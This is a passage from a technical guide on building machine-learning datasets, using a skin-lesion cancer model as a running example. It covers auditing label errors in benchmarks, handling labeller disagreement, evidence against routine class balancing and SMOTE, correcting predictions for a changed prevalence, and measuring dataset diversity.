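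5. Scale each row up to the full number of labels. Of the 1,560 confident predictions in the first row, 60 contradict the label, which suggests that about 80 of the 2,080 "cancer" labels are wrong. The second row suggests that about 12 of the 7,920 "benign" labels are wrong.
6. Rank the suspect photographs by how strongly the model's prediction contradicts the label, and have people check them in that order.

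The separate thresholds matter because models are often less sure about a rare class. With these invented counts, the first estimate matches the true number of wrong labels. The second estimate is wrong because the labeller missed no cancers. The ten photographs in that row show benign lesions that look like cancer. If the builders automatically deleted every suspect photograph, they would lose some of the best examples for teaching a model to distinguish benign lesions from cancer.

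Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which isn't the case when errors are concentrated in group C. A more serious problem is that the model is trained on the labels it is supposed to check. When errors are common and consistent, as with RVL-CDIP's letters and memos, Larson and Leach found that the model learns the wrong convention and predicts it with high confidence. Confident learning finds isolated mistakes in mostly sound labels, so it can't replace a human audit.

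### Wrong answers in published benchmarks

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to find suspect labels in ten well-known test sets, then had people check them. It estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. Correcting the errors did not change the models' rankings, which shifted only when mislabelled examples made up a larger share of the test set. Later audits have reported much higher rates, partly because newer benchmarks contain harder questions and auditors count ambiguous questions as faults.

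Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. Its makers invited the public to report mistakes, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) says they had removed all the questions correctly reported as faulty by April 2025. The research organisation FutureHouse nevertheless concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Zhai, Wang and colleagues then checked the whole exam for *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the exam, but this is not an error rate, because a question could be marked uncertain over an unresolved doubt alone. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average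 after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or answer had been wrong.

Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a model can turn a question in plain English into a database query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found faults in 52.8% of the examples in one such benchmark, BIRD Mini-Dev, and in 62.8% of the examples they could check in another. One question asked about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the official query also included kindergarten. They corrected 100 examples from BIRD's larger development set and retested 16 systems. Some moved by as many as nine places in the ranking, and one rose from seventh to first when its score went from 62% to 81%. With only 100 examples, systems a few points apart could swap places by chance, but the ranking on the uncorrected versions of those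 examples closely matched the ranking on the full development set.

In coding benchmarks, a model changes a piece of software, and hidden tests serve as labels by checking whether the change is right. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. For example, the tests for one problem required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. Because of how the problems were chosen, the figure doesn't apply to the full set of 500, but it means that at least 16% of the set was faulty. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken. The best models had reached 80.3% on it, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks,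 which means that faulty tests can raise scores as well as lower them.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class. Under the new labels, general-purpose models that handle both text and images gained 5 to 6 points, while models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2. One of these, EffNetV2, fell from third to fifth of the ten models. Part of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any of several correct labels, but that doesn't explain why the general-purpose models gained so much more. Models trained on ImageNet have probably learnt some of its labellers' habits.

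A high rate of label errors doesn't always change how models rank. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet pictures in the ImageNet-Hard benchmark had no correct label among the accepted answers. Strict rescoring changed the best model's accuracy by one point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. Rankings change when errors raise some models' scores more than others', and a builder has to rescore the models to find out whether this has happened.

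### When labellers disagree

When two people understand the task and still give different answers, the second opinion can't serve as a check on the first, as it normally would in an audit. The builders then have to decide whose judgement the model should follow, and they should base that decision on the statement of use. If the model will help family doctors decide whom to refer, specialists can say which referrals are worthwhile, but family doctors know better what they can handle themselves.

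A curator whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed needed labels for building styles around the world, and got much better ones from local people who knew the architecture. Volkov and colleagues see a similar weakness in their own work, because all seven of their annotators had a European background and had to look up unfamiliar objects such as the abaya, a robe worn mainly in the Middle East. Neither account measures how much the labels would have changed with different annotators, but dataset builders can do so by giving the same examples to two groups. If two specialists agree on 85% of borderline lesions, and so do two family doctors, but a specialist and a family doctor agree on only 65%, the two groups are probably applying different standards.

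Majority voting removes information about disagreement between labellers. Suppose ten people judge whether comments are insulting, eight from one community and two from another. If only the two recognise a certain insult, the majority label will be "not insulting" every time. Hiring a hundred people in the same proportions would give the same result, because voting cancels random mistakes but preserves a bias that most of the voters share. Zhao and colleagues' participants said that reviewers of academic papers may demand agreement scores and treat a low one as a sign of bad data, even for tasks meant to capture disagreement.

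Builders can keep the disagreement by storing every answer, along with an anonymous number for each labeller and any relevant background that person agreed to share. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 50 human votes for each image in a popular test set. Instead of a single label, a model can then learn from the share of votes $q_k$ for each class $k$. Training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

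which is lowest when the model's probabilities $p_k$ match the votes. Whether a test should accept one answer or several is a separate decision.

Some labelling questions have one right answer, regardless of how people vote. An ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also cite earlier research in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten from untrained workers when the categories were hard to tell apart.

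If seven doctors out of ten say that a lesion is cancer, that doesn't make the probability of cancer 70%, and a laboratory test could prove all seven wrong. Vote shares are the right label for a model that should predict opinions, such as whether doctors would refer a patient. For a model that should predict the diagnosis, they are a temporary substitute until the laboratory result arrives.

### Labels made or checked by models

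Models can now find many errors that people miss. Jin and colleagues built a checking program that ran its own queries against each database before flagging an official answer. Human experts confirmed 83% of its warnings on BIRD Mini-Dev, and it found 41.6% more faulty examples than an earlier expert audit had. Volkov and colleagues describe a study in which annotators re-examined difficult images on which they and OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed. The annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time and otherwise kept their own. Combining human and model answers gave better labels than either alone.

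How well models find wrong labels varies greatly with the data. Guo asked two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On difficult ImageNet pictures, they found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels they both rejected were wrong. On a sample of ordinary ImageNet pictures, they found 47% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, another set of difficult pictures, they found only one of the roughly 14 errors that a human labeller had identified, so relying on them would have made the dataset look much cleaner than it is. OpenAI's automated review of SWE-Bench Pro also judged fewer tasks broken than its engineers did (27.4% compared with 34.1%).

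A model used to check labels may also have been trained on the same kind of labels. One engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that the team trains an initial model, runs it over all the data and sends sequences back for relabelling when the predictions differ sharply from the labels. This catches errors on a scale that human reviewers couldn't match. But if the labellers always misplace a certain road marking, the model will learn to misplace it too, and the check will miss the error.

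Classifiers trained on the same labeling errors can all agree on a wrong label. In RVL-CDIP, some pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set. A builder who trusted this agreement would approve 43 wrong labels and change the other 11 to the same wrong label.

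Checking the labels with a second, unrelated model reduces the problem. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from long conversations, used a model that had neither written nor verified the answers to grade all 1,533 items. Its grading instructions were written before it read any of the items. As a result of the audit, the researchers rewrote 19 answers, removed unsupported parts from another 129, rebuilt 30 items and withdrew 67. But models trained on similar text can miss the same errors, so builders also need some evidence that doesn't come from a model. For the archive, that could be laboratory results for a random sample of the lesions.

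### Signs that cleaning has removed hard or rare cases

Cleaning can go wrong because difficult examples and wrong labels are hard to tell apart from a model's predictions. A WinoGrande creator noticed that a filter for hard puzzles also kept faulty ones, and Guo measured the same effect in images. All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet failed on 1,892 of its pictures. Of those that people could decide on, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11%, or 204 pictures, showed a single object and were correctly labelled, as a builder of a hard test would want. Deleting everything the models missed would remove these pictures along with the errors.

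A filter for label errors may be deleting difficult cases if it removes a larger share of some groups than others. Removing 200 photographs from an archive of 10,000 would shrink it by only 2%. But if 8 of them were cancers from group C, and that group had only 20, it would lose 40% of its cancers. Builders should therefore compare the removal rate for every class and subgroup, and have people recheck a random sample of what the filter removed. If many of the removed labels were right, the filter is deleting difficult cases.

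A sudden rise in test scores is another sign, if the same filter cleaned the test set. The model may have improved, or the test may have become easier. Builders can tell which by using a second, unfiltered test set that people have checked. Guo's results suggest that hard images remain hard after careful checking. On images that most of the classifiers had got wrong, 36 other models scored 22%. They still scored only 44% on the 444 of those images whose labels two separate human checks had confirmed.

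A dataset with no remaining uncertain cases is also suspicious, because people who label thousands of examples nearly always meet some they can't settle. Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 uncertain questions in the published dataset and recorded why each was in doubt and what kind of expert might resolve it. The archive's builders could do the same with a lesion on which two pathologists disagree, leaving it out of the sensitivity calculation until a third has examined it.

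## Deciding whether to balance the classes

Once builders trust the labels, they can count the examples in each class. The skin-lesion archive has 2,000 cancers among its 10,000 photographs, while 10,000 photographs from the family-doctor service would include only 200. Many builders respond to such counts by balancing the classes, which means changing the training data or the weights of its examples until every class counts equally. For data in tables, research since 2022 has found that balancing rarely improves a good model and often makes its probabilities wrong.

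### Shortage and misleading scores

A model may have too few examples of a rare class to learn from. Two hundred cancers, for example, may not include enough of each type on each part of the body for a model to learn to recognise them. Whether there are enough examples depends on the number of cancers, not their share of the dataset. A balanced dataset of 20 cancers and 20 benign lesions would be almost useless, but ten million photographs with 2% cancer would include 200,000 cancers, which is plenty.

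A rare class also makes accuracy misleading. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, describe a model for reading mammograms that was about 97% accurate, but always predicting the more common class would have been 97.68% accurate.

Software often labels a lesion "cancer" only when the predicted probability is above 50%. A lesion with a 30% chance of cancer is then labelled "benign", although 30% may be the right probability. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which 1% of patients had the disease and models with this default cut-off had a median sensitivity of 0%. The models could still rank patients by risk, but they predicted a risk above 50% for hardly anybody.

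Only the shortage calls for more data. Builders can fix the misleading scores by choosing a better measure and a better cut-off.

### The choices, starting with the cheapest

The builders can leave the data alone and move the **cut-off**, the probability at which the model raises a warning. The service's statement of use already sets this at 1%. Moving the cut-off requires no retraining and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the same model can serve users with different priorities. But it works only if the probabilities are reliable, and it doesn't improve the model's predictions of cancer.

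Builders can weight errors by class as well as by skin-tone group. Giving errors on cancers a weight of four would balance the archive. This keeps every photograph, usually takes one line of code, and helps when the software has a fixed cut-off. For many models, though, it has the same effect as including four copies of each cancer photograph, so the predicted probabilities of cancer rise.

**Random undersampling** discards examples of the common class until the classes match. This makes training faster, which matters if there are millions of common examples. It would remove 6,000 of the archive's 8,000 benign lesions and reduce the service's own 10,000 photographs to 400.

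**Random oversampling** keeps every example and repeats those in the rare class. Each cancer picture in the service's collection would appear 49 times. The method is simple, but the model may memorise those 200 pictures, and oversampling also repeats any wrong labels among them.

**Synthesise rare examples.** The best-known method is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which dates from 2002. It picks a rare example $x_i$, picks one of that example's nearest neighbours in the same class (usually from the closest five), $x_j$, and creates a new example somewhere on the line between them:

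$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \sim U(0,1)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one patient is 50 and has a cancer 6 mm wide, and another is 60 and has a cancer 10 mm wide. With $\lambda = 0.25$, SMOTE would generate a patient aged 52.5 with a cancer 7 mm wide. The generated cases are more varied than copies, so a model is less likely to memorise them.

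SMOTE assumes that a record blended from two cancer records also represents a cancer, which may be false. It also suits tables better than photographs, since a blend of two pictures looks like a double exposure. Some researchers therefore blend the features a neural network extracts from the images. Synthetic records don't protect privacy. Intharah and colleagues describe an attack that recovered, on average, 85% of the real rare-class records from a dataset generated by SMOTE.

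**Collecting more images of cancers** is the only remedy on this list that adds real information about cancer. It is also the most expensive, because the service's doctors would have to photograph about 5,000 lesions to find 100 cancers. A specialist hospital could supply the images faster, but its cancers may be easier to recognise than the service's.

### Correcting for a changed prevalence

A model trained on balanced classes learns that half of all lesions are cancer. Bayes' rule shows how to undo this. For a photograph $x$ and a training set with prevalence $\pi$, the odds of cancer are

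$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{cancer})}{P(x\mid \text{benign})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the photograph is of cancers than of benign lesions. If cancers look the same in the training set and in use, and benign lesions do too, this ratio stays the same and only the last factor changes. For a prevalence in use of $\pi'$, the builders can therefore correct the odds by swapping one factor for the other:

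$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds from the model} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a model trained on balanced classes outputs a cancer probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Before looking at the photograph, the odds of cancer were 1 to 1 in the training data, but they are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, at the service. Multiplying the model's odds by 1/49 gives corrected odds of 9/49, or about 0.184, which is a probability of 0.184/1.184, or about 0.155. The table applies the same correction to other outputs.

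| Prevalence in training | Output of 0.1 means | Output of 0.9 means | Output that matches the service's 1% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 0.2% | 15.5% | 33% |
| 20% (the archive as it is) | 0.9% | 42% | 11% |
| 2% (the service's own proportions) | 10% | 90% | 1% |

Bayes' rule also gives a formula for the positive predictive value:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

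A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 0.18/0.26, or 69%, at 20% prevalence and 0.018/0.116, or 15.5%, at 2%. The 15.5% matches the corrected probability above because this test's likelihood ratio is also 9, meaning a positive result is nine times as likely for a cancer as for a benign lesion.

Balancing also sets how heavily a missed cancer counts against an unnecessary referral, without anyone choosing that weight. If a model trained on balanced classes warns when its output reaches 50%, it warns at a true probability of 2%, which treats one missed cancer as being as bad as 49 unnecessary referrals. The service decided on 99, so the model would fail to refer some patients whom the service wants referred.

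### When the formula is not enough

The archive lacks the ordinary moles that family doctors will photograph, so the correction's assumption does not fully hold and the formula gives only a first approximation.

Some training methods break the assumption too. Piccininni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance*, used simulations and records from a large stroke trial to test a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. The correction generally improved calibration, which was very poor without it. But Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that a correction of this kind worked after undersampling but failed after SMOTE, because synthetic cases change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports another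 failure with balanced random forests, which combine many decision trees, each trained on a balanced sample.

The alternative is recalibration, which estimates the correction from cases that the model did not train on. Builders compare predictions with outcomes and fit a curve that converts each prediction into a corrected probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression allows any curve that never slopes downwards. The simplest version multiplies all the odds by the same factor.

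Recalibration requires cases with the right prevalence and known diagnoses. If the service's pilot of 1,000 lesions included 20 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the cancer rate would run from 1.3% to 3.1%. A pilot of this size is enough to correct the overall level of the predictions, but not to estimate the shape of a calibration curve.

### The evidence against routine balancing

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested balancing on logistic regression, a standard method that adds up the evidence from each measurement and converts the total into a probability. Their data covered 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. The models predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of small growths inside it. The researchers trained models on data from 2,695 of the women, which was either unchanged, undersampled, oversampled or treated with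 SMOTE, and tested them on the other 674.

Balancing did not help the models distinguish malignant tumours from benign ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant tumour above a random benign one, was between 0.79 and 0.80 for all the models. But the balanced models overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for every malignant one before balancing, so Bayes' rule predicts a factor of about 4.2. The changed prevalence therefore explains nearly all of the overestimate.

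At the default 50% cut-off, the model trained on untouched data found only 31% of the cancers, with 96% specificity. Lowering its cut-off to 19% had much the same effect as balancing the data. Either change raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75% and reduced specificity to between 74% and 78%. If doctors had used the balanced models to choose patients for treatment at a cut-off of 30% or more, the harm from unnecessary treatment would have outweighed the benefit.

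The researchers then simulated 24 situations 2,000 times each, varying the sample size, the number of measurements and the prevalence. Balancing did not raise the median AUC in any of them. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when the disease was rare.

In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) asked whether stronger models need balancing. They trained seven kinds of model on 73 imbalanced datasets, with random oversampling, SMOTE, one of three SMOTE variants, or no balancing. They chose settings on separate validation data and repeated each experiment seven times with different splits.

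| Model and treatment | AUC | F1 at a 50% cut-off | F1 with a tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network, no balancing | 0.673 | 0.188 | 0.303 |
| Simple neural network, SMOTE | 0.804 | 0.411 | not tested |
| CatBoost, no balancing | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.532 |
| CatBoost, SMOTE | 0.887 | 0.529 | not tested |

CatBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence, was the strongest model in the study. SMOTE greatly improved the weak neural network but left CatBoost's AUC almost unchanged. It raised CatBoost's F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, at the default cut-off, but tuning the cut-off achieved the same gain without synthetic data. Anyone who looked only at F1 at the default cut-off would therefore think SMOTE had worked for CatBoost.

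These results seem to contradict many earlier papers. A 2019 benchmark by György Kovács, for instance, compared 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets and found that SMOTE beat no balancing on average for all four kinds of model it tested. Elor and Averbuch-Elor attribute the difference to the earlier papers' weaker models and to settings chosen on the test data. Intharah and colleagues found the second problem in 35 of 71 studies, which had used results on the evaluation data to choose their own method's settings or the amount of resampling.

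### Later studies

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the findings to more kinds of model in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, which tested six algorithms in 18 simulated situations. Before recalibration, models trained on the original data were at least as well calibrated as those trained on balanced data in every situation. Recalibration corrected the general level of the balanced models' predictions but did not always correct their other calibration errors. But when only 2% of patients had the disease, balancing helped random forests and support vector machines rank patients by risk. After recalibration, a few of these combinations of algorithm and balancing method were also slightly better calibrated than the models trained on the original data.

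*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested class balancing on clinical data rather than in simulations, using ten datasets with 605,842 patients. The original researchers retrained their published models, changing only the class proportions. Balancing lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. It raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. In one model for undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left the AUC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. The study tested only full balancing, so milder adjustments might do less harm.

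Liu's results are more favourable to SMOTE. Across five datasets and two kinds of tree-based model, SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867 with little harm to calibration. But recalibration lowered the AUC to 0.848, eliminating the gain, partly because it used up some of the training data. Liu's main comparison did not recalibrate a model trained on the unbalanced data.

Liu also found that undersampling severely hurt performance on a dataset with 70 common examples for every rare one, where it left only about 50 training examples. Liu mainly blames the tiny sample, because another balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But both samples had the same artificial prevalence of rare examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of prevalence from that of sample size.

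Intharah and colleagues also ran a benchmark, in which SMOTE beat no balancing in 83.5% of comparisons on a score that depends on the cut-off, but in only 49.7% on AUC. When they tried SMOTE with TabPFN-3.5, a recent model pretrained to make predictions from tables, the model's median AUC fell by 0.017.

Reviews that treat class imbalance as a fault may therefore criticise sound studies. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found imbalance in 131 studies of surgical patients and noted that more than half had done nothing to correct it. Many of those teams may have made the right choice, provided they also chose a sensible cut-off.

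### Where balancing does help

Elor and Averbuch-Elor still recommend balancing when builders must use a weak model or cannot change the cut-off. With a strong model and a fixed cut-off, simply duplicating examples from the smaller class worked as well as SMOTE.

Balancing the classes can also help when the dataset is very large. In Andersen and colleagues' study, one dataset had 3.7 million blood-sugar readings from intensive care, of which 1.85% were dangerously low. Undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, possibly because the model was no longer fitted mainly to patterns in the common class. The Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, so the model would be useful for ranking patients but would need recalibration before anyone relied on its probabilities.

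Most of this evidence comes from tables of measurements, and the results may differ for photographs. In *Exploring Dataset-Scale Indicators of Data Quality*, Feuer and Hegde (2023) trained image models to recognise 100 kinds of object and varied the number of pictures in each class. The table shows three of their training sets.

| Training set | Images | Share in the five largest classes | Classes with under 500 images | Accuracy |
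|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, imbalanced | 135,000 | 64% | 64 | 67.7% |
| Largest classes cut down | 53,000 | 18% | 67 | 58.2% |
| Small classes enlarged | 190,000 | 45% | 0 | 82.2% |

Feuer and Hegde found that cutting down the largest classes made the model worse, even though it made the dataset more balanced. Enlarging the small classes helped a great deal, although the dataset remained quite unbalanced. The nine smallest classes, each with fewer than 100 images, caused most of the loss, and Feuer and Hegde advise builders with limited resources to start with those.

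The classes were enlarged with new, real pictures, so the experiment supports collecting more data but provides little evidence about duplicating existing pictures. Some of the gain may also have come from the added pictures sharing a source, ImageNet, with the test images.

Intharah and colleagues describe another approach for images. Builders first train a neural network to learn visual features from the data in its natural proportions, then retrain only its final step on balanced classes. The researchers who proposed this approach reported better results than from balancing the classes throughout training.

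The builders of the skin-lesion model should start by training on the whole archive, without balancing cancers against benign lesions. They can then correct the outputs from 20% prevalence to 2%, recalibrate on the service's own photographs and apply the 1% cut-off. Any money for new data should go first to cancer types with only a few dozen examples and to the ordinary moles that the archive lacks. Balancing the skin-tone groups is a separate decision.

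### Natural and enriched test sets

A test set should keep the natural prevalence if it is meant to show how many of the model's warnings will be correct, how many patients it will refer, or whether its probabilities are calibrated. F1 and accuracy also depend on prevalence. On a test set with equal numbers of cancers and benign lesions, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 90%, nearly six times the value it would have among the family doctors' patients.

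A test set with natural proportions, though, would take about 6,950 of the service's photographs to include the 139 cancers needed to estimate sensitivity within five percentage points. An enriched test set contains extra cancers, for example from patients whose diagnosis the service already knows. It gives a fair estimate of sensitivity and specificity if the builders choose photographs at random within each class. If they pick the most striking cancers, the estimated sensitivity will be too high.

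The builders can then calculate the positive predictive value (PPV) at 2% prevalence, but they still need plenty of benign lesions for a precise estimate. With only 139, the true specificity could be anywhere from 85% to 95% when the measured value is 90%, which puts the PPV between 11% and 27%. With 5,000, the PPV range narrows to between 14.5% and 16.7%.

Adding real cases of a rare class to a test set is different from adding duplicated or invented ones. Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied SMOTE or a similar method to a practical problem. In 46 of them, the researchers had also resampled the test data, so the scores did not measure performance at the natural class proportions. Only two papers assessed calibration.

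### Signs of a wrong choice

The easiest check is to compare the model's average predicted probability with the prevalence, because the two match in a calibrated model. Suppose a model trained on balanced classes has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and gives 0.9 to every lesion that looks suspicious and 0.1 to every lesion that looks harmless. Its average prediction for the service's patients would be 19%, although only 2% of the lesions are cancer.

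The uncorrected outputs would also cause many false alarms. Even the harmless-looking lesions score 10%, above the 1% cut-off, so the doctors would refer all 10,000 patients. After correction, the two outputs become 15.5% and 0.2%, and the doctors would refer 1,160 patients, 180 of them with cancer. There would still be more than five false alarms for every cancer found, but the service has said it will accept far more. A low positive predictive value is therefore a warning sign only if it is lower than the statement of use allows.

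*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a team that gave each person who died by suicide 124 times the weight of each person who did not, so that both classes had equal importance. The team's own graphs showed the effect on calibration. With weights like these, Bayes' rule implies that a person with a true risk of 0.8% would get a prediction of about 50%.

When a model almost never gives a warning, the usual cause is a cut-off left at 50%. If sensitivity rises after balancing but the AUC stays the same, balancing has probably only moved the cut-off.

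Near-perfect scores should also make builders suspicious. If they apply SMOTE before splitting the data, some synthetic training cases will lie between a training case and a test case, so the model will have been trained on data very close to the test data. Intharah and colleagues cite an investigation of research on predicting premature births, which found more than 20 studies with near-perfect results that fell sharply once the investigators split the data first.

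## Checking and widening population diversity

An archive with equal numbers of cancers and benign lesions could still come from one camera and one skin-tone group, so builders have to check population diversity separately from class balance. They should first decide what kind of variety the use requires, because a dataset can vary widely in ways that don't matter to the people the model will serve.

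### Which kind of diversity

*Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers had presented as diverse. Only 52.9% of the makers explained why the data needed to be diverse. Makers used "diverse" to describe the content of the examples, the places the examples came from, the type of text or image, the people shown and the backgrounds of the labellers. Even makers who meant the same thing measured it differently. For example, one dataset with "diverse weather" had nine kinds of weather and another had three.

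*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a set of photographs planned for variety in people, instruments and environments. The same three categories suit the skin-lesion model, whose builders need a range of skin tones, ages and cancer types, a range of phones, and the lighting of ordinary consulting rooms. The country where a doctor took a photograph matters only if it changes one of these factors.

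Size is a poor substitute for this planning. JHU-Crowd's creators argued that the large number of images in their dataset of crowd pictures made it more varied. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues reply that variety doesn't follow automatically from size. Both have a point, because ten times as many photographs from the hospital would give group C 200 cancers instead of 20 but wouldn't include any phone pictures.

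After choosing a trait, builders have to decide what counts as a diverse mix. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish three concepts of diversity. Under the egalitarian concept, a set is most diverse when every group has an equal share. Under the representative concept, it is most diverse when its proportions match a reference population, which is the same as reflection. Under the normic concept, a set is more diverse when it departs from a dominant group or gives extra weight to people whom society has excluded.

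These concepts can rank the same sets differently. Suppose a population is 40% group W and 20% each X, Y and Z. One sample is 60% W, 20% X and 20% Y, and another is 20% X, 20% Y and 60% Z. An egalitarian measure gives both the same score, because both split 60/20/20 and the score doesn't depend on which group has which share. The first is closer to the population, since matching it would mean replacing 20% of the first sample but 40% of the second. (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga say the second is closer.) If W has long dominated Z, the second sample ranks higher under the normic concept.

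Nobody can say whether a dataset is diverse without first choosing a concept of diversity. This choice also explains some apparent conflicts between diversity and fairness. For example, sampling a small group in proportion to its numbers may give a model too few examples to perform well for that group, but this is an objection to proportional sampling rather than to diversity in general.

People often defend diversity by citing research in which mixed teams solve hard problems better than uniform teams. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that this reasoning doesn't apply to the people recorded in a dataset, because they aren't working together to solve a problem. Builders need separate evidence that a more diverse dataset produces a better model.

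### Counting groups

Ecologists have long measured the variety of species in a habitat, and *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) adapts their measures to datasets. Richness is the number of groups present. Evenness is how equal the groups' shares are, and dominance is the largest group's share. The effective number of groups combines richness and evenness. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which equals the number of equal-sized groups that would have the same entropy. The archive's entropy of 0.31 gives $e^{0.31} = 1.36$ effective groups.

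| Measure | Archive | Service's patients | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of the largest group | 92% | 80% | 33% |
| Evenness (entropy divided by its maximum) | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Effective number of groups | 1.36 | 1.85 | 3 |

As with entropy itself, the most diverse sample is not the one that best reflects the service's patients.

A summary figure can also hide the loss of a small group. If the archive had nobody from group C and 93% from A, its effective number would fall only from 1.36 to 1.29. Its evenness would rise from 0.28 to 0.37, because the formula would use the maximum for two groups instead of three. Builders should therefore report richness alongside evenness. They don't need every available measure, since Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar found many of them redundant in a comparison of 20 facial expression datasets.

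These formulas require a record of each person's group. *Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples* (Keswani and Celis, 2021) gives a way to estimate the balance between two groups without one. A builder labels a small control set, half from each group, and measures how similar the dataset's items are to each half on average. Suppose two pictures have an average similarity of 0.7 if they show people of the same gender and 0.5 if they don't, a gap of 0.2. If a collection's average similarity to the women's half is 0.156 lower than to the men's, the estimated difference between the two shares is 0.156 divided by 0.2, or 0.78. That corresponds to 11% women and 89% men.

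The method assumes that people in the control set look like people of the same group in the dataset. Its error grows as the gap between the two similarities shrinks. It can reveal a large imbalance with little effort, but it is poorly suited to finding a group that makes up 1% of an archive.

### The Vendi Score

No list of groups captures every way in which photographs differ. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended the effective number to items without categories. The builder chooses a function that scores the similarity of any two items, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The scores for $n$ items fill an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. The next step is to find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, which show how the set's variety is spread over independent directions. The score is then

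$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Suppose two of three photographs show similar moles, with a similarity of 0.8, and the third is unlike either:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $K/3$ are 0.600, 0.333 and 0.067, which gives a Vendi Score of 2.35. The set is about as varied as 2.35 completely different photographs. If the first two were identical, the score would be 1.89, and if all three had nothing in common, it would be 3.

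The Vendi Score depends on what the builder counts as similar. If two photographs get a similarity of 1 when they come from the same skin-tone group and 0 otherwise, the archive's Vendi Score is 1.36, the same as its effective number of groups. If similarity is based on the camera instead, the Vendi Score is 1, the lowest possible, because the same camera took every photograph. For pictures and text, builders usually calculate similarity from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns so that related items get similar lists. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues recommend trying several kinds of embedding.

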